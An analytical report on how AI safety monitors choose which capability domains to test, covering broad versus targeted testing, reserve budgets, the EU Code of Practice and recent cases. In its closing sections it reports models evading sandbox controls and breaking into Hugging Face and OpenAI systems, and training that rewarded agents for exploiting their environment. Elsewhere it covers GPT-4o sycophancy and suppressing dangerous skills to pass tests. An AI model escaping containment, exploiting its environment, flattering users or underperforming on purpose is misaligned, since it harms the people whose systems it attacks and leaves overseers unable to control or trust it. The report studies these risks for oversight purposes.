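The jumps in cyber skill that AISI measured in spring 2026 and that OpenAI found in Astra that August fit the same pattern. But most of the large monitors already cover cybersecurity, and people found these jumps because they were testing it so closely. The jumps are good evidence that abrupt progress still happens, but they don't help much in estimating how often it happens in fields that nobody tests.

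Ganguli and colleagues add that people may not know a model has a whole area of skill until someone happens to ask for it. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic. A monitor therefore can't infer from a product's purpose which fields to test.

Ganguli and colleagues also used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to have language models predict who would reoffend. They oppose this use and ran the experiment to illustrate how a harmful ability could emerge unnoticed. But they thought of it because critics had already objected to machine predictions of reoffending. Someone who tests widely still has to think of what to test, and will tend to think of things people already worry about.

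A light test can also miss a skill even when it covers the right field. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws on a standard test. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a better set-up, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A broad survey that relied on the first test would have wrongly recorded the model as weak at this skill. Broad coverage therefore protects against surprise jumps in capability only when its light tests are good enough to reveal them.

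### People overlook what a list leaves out

A list can also mislead the people who use it. The classic evidence comes from fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree for a car that fails to start and asked how likely each branch was to be the cause. The trees had four to eight branches, including a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems".

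When the researchers removed some of the branches, people should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", since the car could still fail for those reasons. Even experienced garage mechanics raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have, and people without that experience did worse. If the missing branches accounted for 40% of failures, someone who adjusted like the mechanics would add about 20 points to "all other problems" and wrongly assign the other 20 to the causes still listed, such as the battery and the fuel system.

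Splitting one branch into two also made people think it was more important, while adding detail to the tree had little effect. People who read lists of AI hazards might make the same mistake. When OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into three, a reader could have concluded that autonomy had become a bigger share of the danger simply because it had more entries.

The experiment applies only partly to AI monitoring. The researchers knew which causes they had removed, so they could calculate how far people underestimated them. Nobody can do that calculation for OpenAI or AISI, because nobody has the full tree for AI. The participants were also estimating probabilities from a diagram, whereas monitors can spend months looking for hazards and arguing with colleagues. The mechanics' better performance suggests that expertise helps, but no monitor has experience of AI catastrophes comparable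 to a mechanic's experience of cars that won't start.

The reason people make this mistake also matters. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the remaining branches. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. If people forget causes, monitors could write down the hazards they can think of before reading anyone else's list. If the branches are unclear, better definitions might be enough. If people trust the author too much, an official list from a respected institute could do more damage than a rough one.

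Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and likewise concluded that a classification of risks will almost always miss some. Citing their work, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such classifications may convey "a misleading sense of completeness" when there is little empirical data. They also see a gap in many AI companies' frameworks, which concentrate on what models can do and are inclined to do, and pay less systematic attention to the tools a model can use, who has access to it, and where people use it.

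Still, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend making lists, because people who search without structure will probably miss even more. They want each company to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risk and to review them every few months. A good classification can reveal its own gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind arranged accident scenarios in a grid, with the technical sources of misalignment on one side and the paths to catastrophe on the other, and two of the six cells had no examples. Koessler and Schuett also applied a general scheme for global catastrophes that mentioned AI only as a weapon. They used it to describe another danger, in which food supplies collapse because they depend entirely on AI systems that people trust too much.

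So the psychological evidence counts against limiting the search to the hazards on a list, as a monitor does when it devotes all its resources to them, but not against using a list.

### Training for the test

A developer that knows in advance what a test will contain can prepare the model for it. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but they have a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous skills, where a high score may delay a release.

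Suppose 1,000 tasks matter in some hazard domain, and a model can do 60% of them. The published test contains 100 of the 1,000. If the company trains the model to fail those 100, its score will drop from 60% to zero, although it can still do 540 of the 1,000 tasks. Engineers who fix each problem that a test reveals could produce the same result without intending to cheat.

Developers respond to published measurements, sometimes for the better. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, describe Gender Shades, a 2018 audit that found that image-analysis systems from five companies performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. IBM updated its systems to reduce the bias. This is the response auditors want, provided the improvement extends beyond the kinds of photographs they used.

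Monitors can fairly easily counter training for the test by publishing the domain and keeping the questions secret. In the example, a fresh random sample from the 1,000 tasks would give a score of about 54%, so the trick would fail. Testers could also insist on a version of the model without safety training, or train the model further to bring back a suppressed skill. All of this is possible with a short list of domains, so gaming is mainly a reason to change the questions.

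It gives a more modest reason to test other domains. If a company knows that outsiders will look at only four fields, its safety staff will have trouble getting money for a fifth. Even a few tests in other fields that the company can't predict would help them justify asking for it.

### Harms that cross no threshold

Thresholds work best for a danger that arrives with a particular model. Some researchers worry more about harms that build up from many small changes. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, in which an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, with accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed.

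Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a related path in which people could gradually lose their influence even if no AI system tried to seize power and each replacement of people by AI seemed sensible at the time. Governments and businesses serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and customers. That dependence weakens as AI systems take over more of what people contribute.

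OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes many slow harms by design. In principle, people can stop a slow harm at many points, but they may never agree that it is time to act.

Slow increases can also escape notice in a domain already on the list. Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies often measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. Some use their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a company allows each release to be at most 10% riskier than the last. If every release is 5% riskier, they will all pass, and after fifteen releases the risk will have doubled. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, prevents it.

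Testing models in more fields probably wouldn't reveal gradual harms either, which is a difficulty for supporters of broad coverage. If a town council lets a model draft all its planning decisions, the worry is that hundreds of councils might do the same, and that after ten years nobody on the staff could do the work without it. This could happen even if the model had no remarkable skill. Evidence of it would come from records of how organisations use AI, so this argument supports measuring society more broadly.

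### A proposal for governments

Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments do much of that measuring by building permanent capacity to track both the AI systems already in use and the development of new capabilities. Their suggested projects include recording concrete harms caused by AI, following adoption sector by sector, holding competitions to find flaws in widely used vision systems, and tracking who controls talent, data and computing power.

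One argument for continuous measurement is that it would help governments recognise when they need expert advice. Officials often convene experts to study a new AI problem, but they have to know about the problem before they can choose the experts, and routine measurement could alert them to it. It would also allow comparisons between fields. If AI for attacking computer systems were developing much faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into defence, but it would have to track both to notice the gap.

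Whittlestone and Clark are optimistic about how much governments can foresee. They point out that the technologies affecting society in 2021 had been in research and development for well over a decade. Ganguli and colleagues, in a paper Clark co-wrote and published six months later, stress how unpredictable specific abilities are, which is somewhat at odds with that optimism. The two views are compatible if governments can see which broad fields are advancing but not which skill will appear next. In that case, officials could use Whittlestone and Clark's early warnings to decide where to look, but someone would still have to test the models.

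The proposal may also give governments too little access. Whittlestone and Clark would have governments examine publicly sold products, without special access to a company's internal information. The models that caused the greatest alarm in the summer of 2026, Astra and the ones that broke into Hugging Face, weren't on sale at the time. *The Closing Window* calls for stronger powers, including mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and legal protection for employees who speak out.

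Whittlestone and Clark would let a government choose priority domains rather than measure everything equally. They recommend starting with small pilot projects that meet a clear policy need and have specific officials lined up to use the results. They worry that a measurement body could produce information nobody in government can act on. Supporters of concentrated testing have the same worry about broad coverage in general.

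### Too many harmless findings

Models constantly acquire new skills, and nearly all of them are harmless. A team that investigates these skills has less time to study biological weapons and cyberattacks, which experts have already described as ways people could die.

False alarms will add to the workload. If a monitor runs 200 separate tests, each with a 5% probability of looking alarming by chance, there will be about ten false alarms per round on average, even if nothing is wrong. Repeating those ten tests with new questions would reduce this to an average of one false alarm every two rounds. But a repeat can show only that a skill is real. Somebody has to write a threat model to find out whether it's dangerous, so broad testing creates more threat modeling, which it was supposed to make less necessary.

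Harmless findings have some uses. Barnett and Thiergart mention that tests can show how AI abilities develop, give early warning of which jobs companies may automate, and provide shared evidence for debates about regulation. These are good reasons for a science agency or a labour ministry to pay for broad measurement, but weaker ones for a small team charged with preventing catastrophes.

### Resilience instead of measurement

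Another way to deal with unforeseen dangers is to prepare to recover from them instead of trying to find them. Parents who can't list every accident a toddler might have can still learn first aid. Similarly, spare hospital capacity, tested backups and staff who can run a water plant by hand would reduce the damage from many disasters, whether or not anyone had predicted them and whether or not AI was involved.

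The case for broad coverage itself strengthens this objection. The more convinced someone is that nobody can foresee the next threat, the less they should expect from a tester who has to think of the right question, whereas resilience doesn't require anyone to do so.

Resilience depends on having time to recover, so there is no good substitute for early detection when a danger moves too fast to allow it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could lead to a loss of control. Society would then have had no chance to adapt to the model before the damage began. Similarly, a fast enough pandemic might overwhelm any realistic number of hospital beds.

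Nobody can afford a backup for everything, so efforts to build resilience also need priorities. The measurements that Whittlestone and Clark propose could make resilience cheaper by showing which sectors depend most on AI, which would help a government decide where to keep people who can do the work without it.

The case for broad coverage also depends on who holds the budget. An AI company can move its testers from cybersecurity to open-ended testing within weeks, but it can't reassign them to hospital care. A government could spend the same money on hospitals, so to justify funding a measurement office, it would need to show that the office would save more lives.

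## Mixed designs that reserve part of the budget

A mixed design spends most of the budget on named hazard domains, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A fixed part, the untargeted reserve, pays for tests outside those domains. Supporters of this design think the named hazards deserve the most thorough tests, but also believe that the list leaves something out.

Reserving part of the budget means studying the named domains in less depth, and the biology trial that used about 22,600 hours without settling its question suggests that they need most of the resources they have. The reserve will also miss much of what a fully broad programme would examine. In return, the monitor gets some protection against a poorly chosen list of domains, and it knows in advance how much of the budget this will take.

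Almost any monitor could promise to look beyond its named domains, so a mixed design has to specify how it will do this. It needs a reserve that managers can't divert to other work, a way of choosing what the reserve funds, and rules for adding domains to the list and removing them.

### Keeping the reserve

Suppose a laboratory has 100 tester-weeks for each new model and sets ten aside. During testing, the cyber team finds that the model may be close to a threshold and asks for the reserved tester-weeks. The request is reasonable, because the cyber team can describe a specific danger and the reserve's testers can't. But later requests will be just as reasonable, so a manager who decides case by case will end up without a reserve. The manager needs a rule against approving such requests, or at least a duty to report each one to somebody outside the laboratory.

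Emergencies in the named domains do happen, as OpenAI's experience with Astra showed, and a laboratory should keep separate money for them. It should also budget separately for following up on what testers find using the reserve. Otherwise they might find one promising lead in the first week and spend the other nine confirming it instead of searching for more.

### Choosing what to test outside the list

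One option is to draw tasks at random from a source such as a catalogue of work tasks or a sample of what customers ask the model to do. If testers draw 60 tasks and none gives an alarming result, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty tasks in the catalogue would. Developers can't predict the draw, so they can't train for it. However, if one task in a thousand is dangerous, 60 draws have only about a 6% chance of including one, and more draws won't reveal dangers that are missing from the catalogue.

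A monitor that rotates through 40 fields, examining five per quarter, would cover them all in two years. That is a long gap between examinations, because at the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold. Developers would also know when each field was due, unless the monitor shuffled the order.

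The monitor could instead ask experts to look outside the list. An expert can follow a hunch to something no catalogue lists, but may stick to familiar worries. If the expert finds nothing, it's hard to say how much danger remains, whereas a random sample allows an estimate.

A monitor can combine these methods, for example by choosing fields at random and giving an expert a week to search each one.

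### Adding and removing domains

Suppose the reserve's testers find that a model is surprisingly good at rescheduling freight trains, and one of them wonders whether somebody could use it to paralyse a rail network. Other testers should repeat the result with new tasks. A rail specialist should then try to write a threat model, and a named person should decide by a fixed date whether to add the field to the list. Without the date, findings like this will accumulate and nobody will decide what to do about them.

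The criteria for joining the list also need some flexibility. OpenAI tracks a capability only if tests can closely measure its potential for severe harm, and a new discovery will usually fail that condition because nobody has built the test yet. The field could instead be listed provisionally for two testing rounds, with simple precautions such as restricted access, while specialists work out whether the path to harm is real.

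If domains are only ever added to the list, they will eventually use up the reserve. If each domain takes 15 of the 100 weeks, six domains leave ten weeks for the reserve, and a seventh would need all ten plus five more.

Testers have good reason to stop testing a domain if the threat model turns out to be wrong or another test reliably gives an earlier warning. They also have good reason to stop if every new model easily passes the threshold, because they learn nothing from another pass and the developer can keep the safeguards in place.

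A removed domain should go back into the pool the reserve draws from, because removing it might have been a mistake. If OpenAI did this for persuasion, its testers would have some chance of finding an unexpected jump in persuasive skill.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has put parts of such a design into a voluntary code that AI companies can sign. Signatories can use the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models with "systemic risk". This is roughly a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

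Signatories must always assess four named risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

They must also look for other risks. Measure 2.1 requires "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". The company starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider serious incidents, near misses, what it has learned from monitoring released models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It then considers where each risk would come from and how it would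 behave, including how fast it could develop and whether anyone could reverse the damage. After that, it decides which risks are systemic.

Most of this is desk work, but Measure 3.2 also requires exploring the model itself. A company's evaluations must include some open-ended tests, in which testers look for behaviour nobody expected, the limits of the model's abilities and any emergent properties. The stated purpose is a better "understanding of the systemic risk".

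The words "the systemic risk" limit this a lot, because Measure 3.2 is part of a commitment to analyse each risk the company has already identified. A company that has identified cyber offence could comply by letting testers search freely for unexpected ways the model might help an attacker. That could be very useful, since AISI's work shows how much testers can still learn about cyber skills. But nobody would have to examine the model's abilities in a field where the company had identified no risk.

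The staffing rules make this narrow reading more likely in practice. Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, for which the Code suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Specialists in one risk, such as cybersecurity, will probably stay within their field even when they have permission to explore.

The Code can be read more generously, since it calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Any strange behaviour that testers notice is also information about the model, and the company must consider relevant information when it next identifies risks. A finding outside the four named risks would therefore count, although the Code doesn't require the company to fund a search for one.

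The Code is stronger on how companies must handle a new risk once they identify it. A company must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and say how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if such levels wouldn't be suitable. This works much like a provisional listing, because a company can start managing a new risk before anyone knows where the threshold should be.

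Signatories must also reassess their whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate, for instance after a serious near miss or a material change in what a model can do.

Removing a risk is harder, because a company can't drop any of the four named risks, however little its tests reveal. It can, however, do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The company can then skip the independent external evaluation for that risk. This could free up a good deal of money, but the Code doesn't direct any of it towards open-ended testing.

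### What the Commission has asked for since

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

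According to Mondaq, the safety requests covered model safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The list doesn't include open-ended testing, although a company could hardly describe its evaluations fully without mentioning it. The Commission sent the requests to providers under the AI Act itself, so it wasn't checking only companies that had signed the Code.

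The timing suggests that known dangers prompted the questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions came a few weeks after a series of cybersecurity incidents at large AI laboratories. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity. She warned that models might later help people develop biological weapons. Both dangers are among the Code's four named risks. A regulator has good reason to ask about a recent incident, but the cyber team in the earlier example also had good reason to want the reserve's ten weeks.

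Two later documents bear more directly on the parts of a mixed design. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released by its publications office on 28 October, covers how companies should divide responsibility for systemic risk. The Code requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report concentrates on who those people should be, which it treats as the part of the Code that most needs clarification.

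If resources go to whoever is responsible for each named risk, unmodeled threats could be left uncovered, because nobody can be responsible for a risk that nobody has identified. A company could fix this by making someone responsible for searching for such threats and giving them a budget to match the job.

On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks, among other things, how evaluators could expand the scope of an assessment once it has begun and how to resolve disputes about this. For now, it is only collecting opinions. The answers matter for a reserve because an evaluator who came to test cyber skills and noticed something odd in another field would need permission to pursue it, and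 the company might have commercial reasons to refuse.

### Open-ended red teaming after risk modeling

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives open-ended red teaming a clearer role. In this kind of testing, people deliberately try to make a system fail or behave dangerously, and they don't have to stay within a list of risk categories.

In their framework, a company does as much work as possible before the final training run. It reviews the literature on AI risks, writes detailed scenarios of how a model could cause harm, and sets a risk tolerance, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. From the scenarios it derives pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair is for a sign of danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the other is for how well the safeguards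 must work once the model reaches that score. If the company can't make the safeguards work that well, it must pause development until it can.

During training and preparation for release, a company still has to measure the signs of danger and use open-ended red teaming to find what the scenarios missed. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, a model's ability to take in a large amount of text at once. With a long enough context, a user could supply documents containing knowledge about biological weapons that the model did not learn in training. The danger would still be biological, but a company that had assumed the model could help only through what it learned in training would have to revise its risk assessment to include this new route.

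Under the framework, reviewers sort findings in several stages, with more thorough analysis for problems that prove significant. A new high-severity risk gets its own risk analysis, which can lead to new thresholds and, through them, to a pause in development. An unforeseen risk can therefore, in principle, have the same consequences as one the company foresaw.

A company may exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the company must document its reasons. Lack of evidence for a risk isn't enough to exclude it, so the list of risks to cover could become very long. Campos and colleagues ask for "adequate resources" for red teaming but don't reserve a particular share for it.

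This order of work lets red teamers avoid repeating scenarios the company has already covered, and early preparation saves time at the end. But it also means that red teamers will tend to find surprises late. A finding made three weeks before a launch would require new scenarios, new thresholds and perhaps new safeguards, just when a delay is most expensive. Managers would have a strong incentive to decide that the finding wasn't severe enough for further analysis.

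Campos and colleagues partly address this by requiring outside red teams as well as internal ones, and by asking companies not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. A company could also start the search earlier, on the previous model or on unfinished versions of the new one. This would miss abilities that appear only at the end of training but leave more time to deal with the rest.

### A longer list is still a list

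A third approach tries to make the list itself much more complete. It comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft. They trace what could follow from an initial fault, work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, and then estimate how likely each path is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts the method to AI systems.

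Their assessors start from a taxonomy of the system's aspects rather than from a few well-known dangers. The aspects include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. For each aspect, the assessors ask what hazards it could create, trace how these could lead to harm in society, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

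Parents could do something similar with a toddler. They would go through everything she can do (reach, grip, climb, open) and ask what each ability could lead to in every room, instead of listing dangers such as the stove, the stairs and the pond. They would probably find the bleach under the sink, which wasn't on the original list, but they would miss any danger that depended on an ability they had forgotten to write down.

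This method broadens the list, perhaps very effectively, but it doesn't sample outside that list. An assessor still has to think of each hazard while looking at a heading. The method also doesn't set aside testing time for behaviour that fits none of the headings.

A reserve could still use a taxonomy as a source of test subjects. An appendix to the EU Code has a suitable one, with non-exhaustive lists of 14 capabilities, 10 behavioural tendencies and 13 other sources of risk. Taking one item from each list gives 1,820 combinations. A monitor could draw 20 at random and give each to a tester for a few days. One draw might combine control of physical systems, collusion with other models and weak human oversight. Many combinations would be dull or make little sense, but testers would explore some that no committee would have picked.

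### What twelve companies promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One or two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four risk domains, usually some combination of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on committing to search for unknown risks before release, and nine scored zero. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process.

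The best scores on related criteria show which parts of a mixed design companies have written down.

| Commitment | Best score | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the main known risks | 63% | OpenAI |
| Search for unknown risks before release | 10% | No company higher |
| Use red-team findings to update risk models | 10% | No company higher |
| Search for new risks after release | 50% | Meta and Cohere |
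| Bring risks found after release into the assessment | 75% | Meta |

Meta comes closest to having a rule for adding domains. Its framework provides for regular threat-modeling workshops, which may lead the company to add new risk domains. But the process for adding them starts only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so a model that could do most of the steps might not trigger it.

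Companies also say little about why they leave risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining their exclusions. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication partly because studies of them lack mature methods and clear threat models. This nearly reverses the rule Campos and colleagues propose. Evidence about a new danger is almost always immature, so a company that follows Cohere's reasoning would exclude most of the dangers a reserve is meant to find.

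At least one company has promised more in the past. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI included a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk" and described its categories as almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues therefore treat the gap in current frameworks as partly new.

The study scores written commitments, so a company that searches widely without promising to would get no credit. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the study counted only what was in its framework. Companies can also break their commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. And because the scores depend on whether a framework describes a process, they are weak evidence of how good the process is.

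Some of the scores may also be out of date. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, rather than version 3, and came too early to include OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Newer documents may contain more commitments, since the EU Code requires a process for identifying further risks.

Finally, the criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three people worked on both papers, so some of the people scoring the companies helped design the standard. This matters less for the near-zero scores than for the middling ones, because a reader can easily check whether a company's framework describes any search for unknown risks.

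### Research categories are a waiting list

Besides its three tracked categories, OpenAI has five research categories, including sandbagging and autonomous replication. These are useful, and a mixed design could use such a list for provisional entries, but they aren't an untargeted reserve.

Sandbagging could become an OpenAI research category only after somebody there had thought of it, so money spent studying it goes to a hazard that has already been described, however immature the threat model. Adding ten more categories would still not give anyone at OpenAI the job of looking for hazards outside the list. Naming a category also doesn't commit any testing time to it, so a company could have a long list of research categories and test for none of them.

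The scores in the SaferAI study reflect this difference. OpenAI got the highest mark for covering known risks, partly because it divides autonomy into these finer categories, but it scored no more than 10% on searching for unknown risks.

### Does anyone publish the size of a reserve?

The EU Code requires companies to give evaluation teams "adequate" computing budgets, staff and engineering support. Its suggested minimum for most risks and methods is 20 business days, but its rules on evaluation resources don't set a share of the budget or time for open-ended testing.

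The twelve company frameworks are unlikely to contain a figure. To score well on searching for unknown risks, a company had to describe the time, resources and access that its open-ended red team received. No framework scored above 10%, and one that gave a number presumably would have. A company might still publish a figure in a document that Stelling and colleagues didn't assess, such as a model card.

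Without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its reserve or spent it on the latest emergency. The AI Office can learn more because, before releasing a model, signatories must send it a report that describes the resources their evaluation teams received. The Office could ask them to list open-ended testing separately and to say how much of it fell outside the risks they had already named. How large that share should be depends on how much such testing finds.

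## Whether recent harms were on the lists

If the AI harms of 2025 and 2026 came mostly from fields nobody had thought to name, they are a strong argument for testing outside the lists. If they came from fields companies were already testing, or had chosen not to test, open-ended testing would have helped much less.

In all seven cases below, somebody had described the hazard beforehand. But this doesn't clearly favor short lists, because something actually went wrong in four of the cases, and in three of those the hazard wasn't among the severe dangers that companies usually list.

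### Four classes of case

"The list" here means the severe hazards that a developer had committed to test for at the time. A case can then fall into one of four classes:

- **Named and caught.** The hazard was on the list, and the developer's tests gave a warning.
- **Named, but in another form.** The hazard was on the list, but the event took a form that the tests didn't cover.
- **Considered and left out.** People had described the hazard, but the developer kept it off the list and out of its release tests.
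- **Named by nobody.** The hazard was an unmodeled threat.

"Considered and left out" covers both hazards that staff deliberately excluded and hazards they discussed for months without anybody writing a test.

| Case | Class | Who noticed | Is the placement disputable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology threshold, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Named and caught | OpenAI and outside assessors | Yes. It may have been a false alarm |
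| High cyber threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Named and caught | OpenAI | Somewhat. OpenAI acted as a precaution |
| Critical cyber threshold, Astra, September 2026 | Named and caught | OpenAI | No |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Named, but in another form | Hugging Face | Yes. OpenAI had earlier warnings |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Considered and left out | Users, after some testers had doubts | Yes. Nobody may have spelled out the path to harm |
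| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Considered and left out | Researchers | Not much |
| Sexualized images made with Grok, early 2026 | Considered and left out | The public | Yes. It depends on what xAI tested |
| No case | Named by nobody | | |

### Three thresholds

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. Biology was one of the three tracked categories in the framework OpenAI had published that April, so the company's staff had tests ready.

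OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) devotes much of its length to the results, which were mixed. On questions about repairing flawed laboratory procedures, the model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. On a different set, about hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print, it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts. SecureBio, an outside group, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The product apparently changed around the time of some of SecureBio's other tests. After that, the agent reasoned for about 15 seconds before answering and did worse than o3, so SecureBio may have been measuring a weakened system in those tests.

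OpenAI found no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. It reasoned that each recent model had improved only a little, but that several small improvements could add up to crossing the threshold. That reasoning avoids the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's alarm may still have been false, since AI didn't help novices with the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. That trial was too small to prove OpenAI wrong, but nobody has confirmed the danger, so "caught" overstates what happened.

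The evidence on cyber is firmer. In July 2025, no model could complete OpenAI's simulation of an online retailer's network unless testers supplied part of the code. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. On 5 February 2026, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch.

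OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three tests that decision rested on. The model must solve puzzles from hacking competitions, find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and attack a practice network from start to finish. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, but OpenAI considers that necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because nobody defends the practice network.

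The difference from the previous model was small in places. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%, a gap of about three attempts given 34 challenges with three attempts each. When the difference between models on either side of a threshold is this close to noise, there is good reason to take precautions early, as OpenAI did.

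Astra's Critical rating, less than seven months later, rested on stronger evidence. OpenAI first ran a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers in training, so the company built a new version from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Specialists then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with added protections against harmful cyber use, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) alongside it.

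Supporters of concentrated testing can reasonably point to this sequence. OpenAI had named cybersecurity in December 2023, kept replacing tests that had become too easy, predicted one threshold crossing three months ahead and took expensive precautions at the next. A tester given a week to look for problems of any kind probably couldn't have done the same.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Cybersecurity was also on the list in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks for the test.

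According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. In its first account, OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In its August account, it attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol.

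The testers were measuring whether the models could attack a system, but not whether they would stay inside the test, which is a question of conduct rather than skill. The case therefore belongs in the class of named hazards that took another form.

OpenAI had arguably named this form too. Fifteen months earlier, in its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It also made "Undermining Safeguards" a research category.

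OpenAI also had more specific warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the same report as describing signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

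On this evidence, the incident was partly a failure to respond, which a larger search budget doesn't fix. More open-ended testing in June would probably have revealed something that one of OpenAI's teams already knew.

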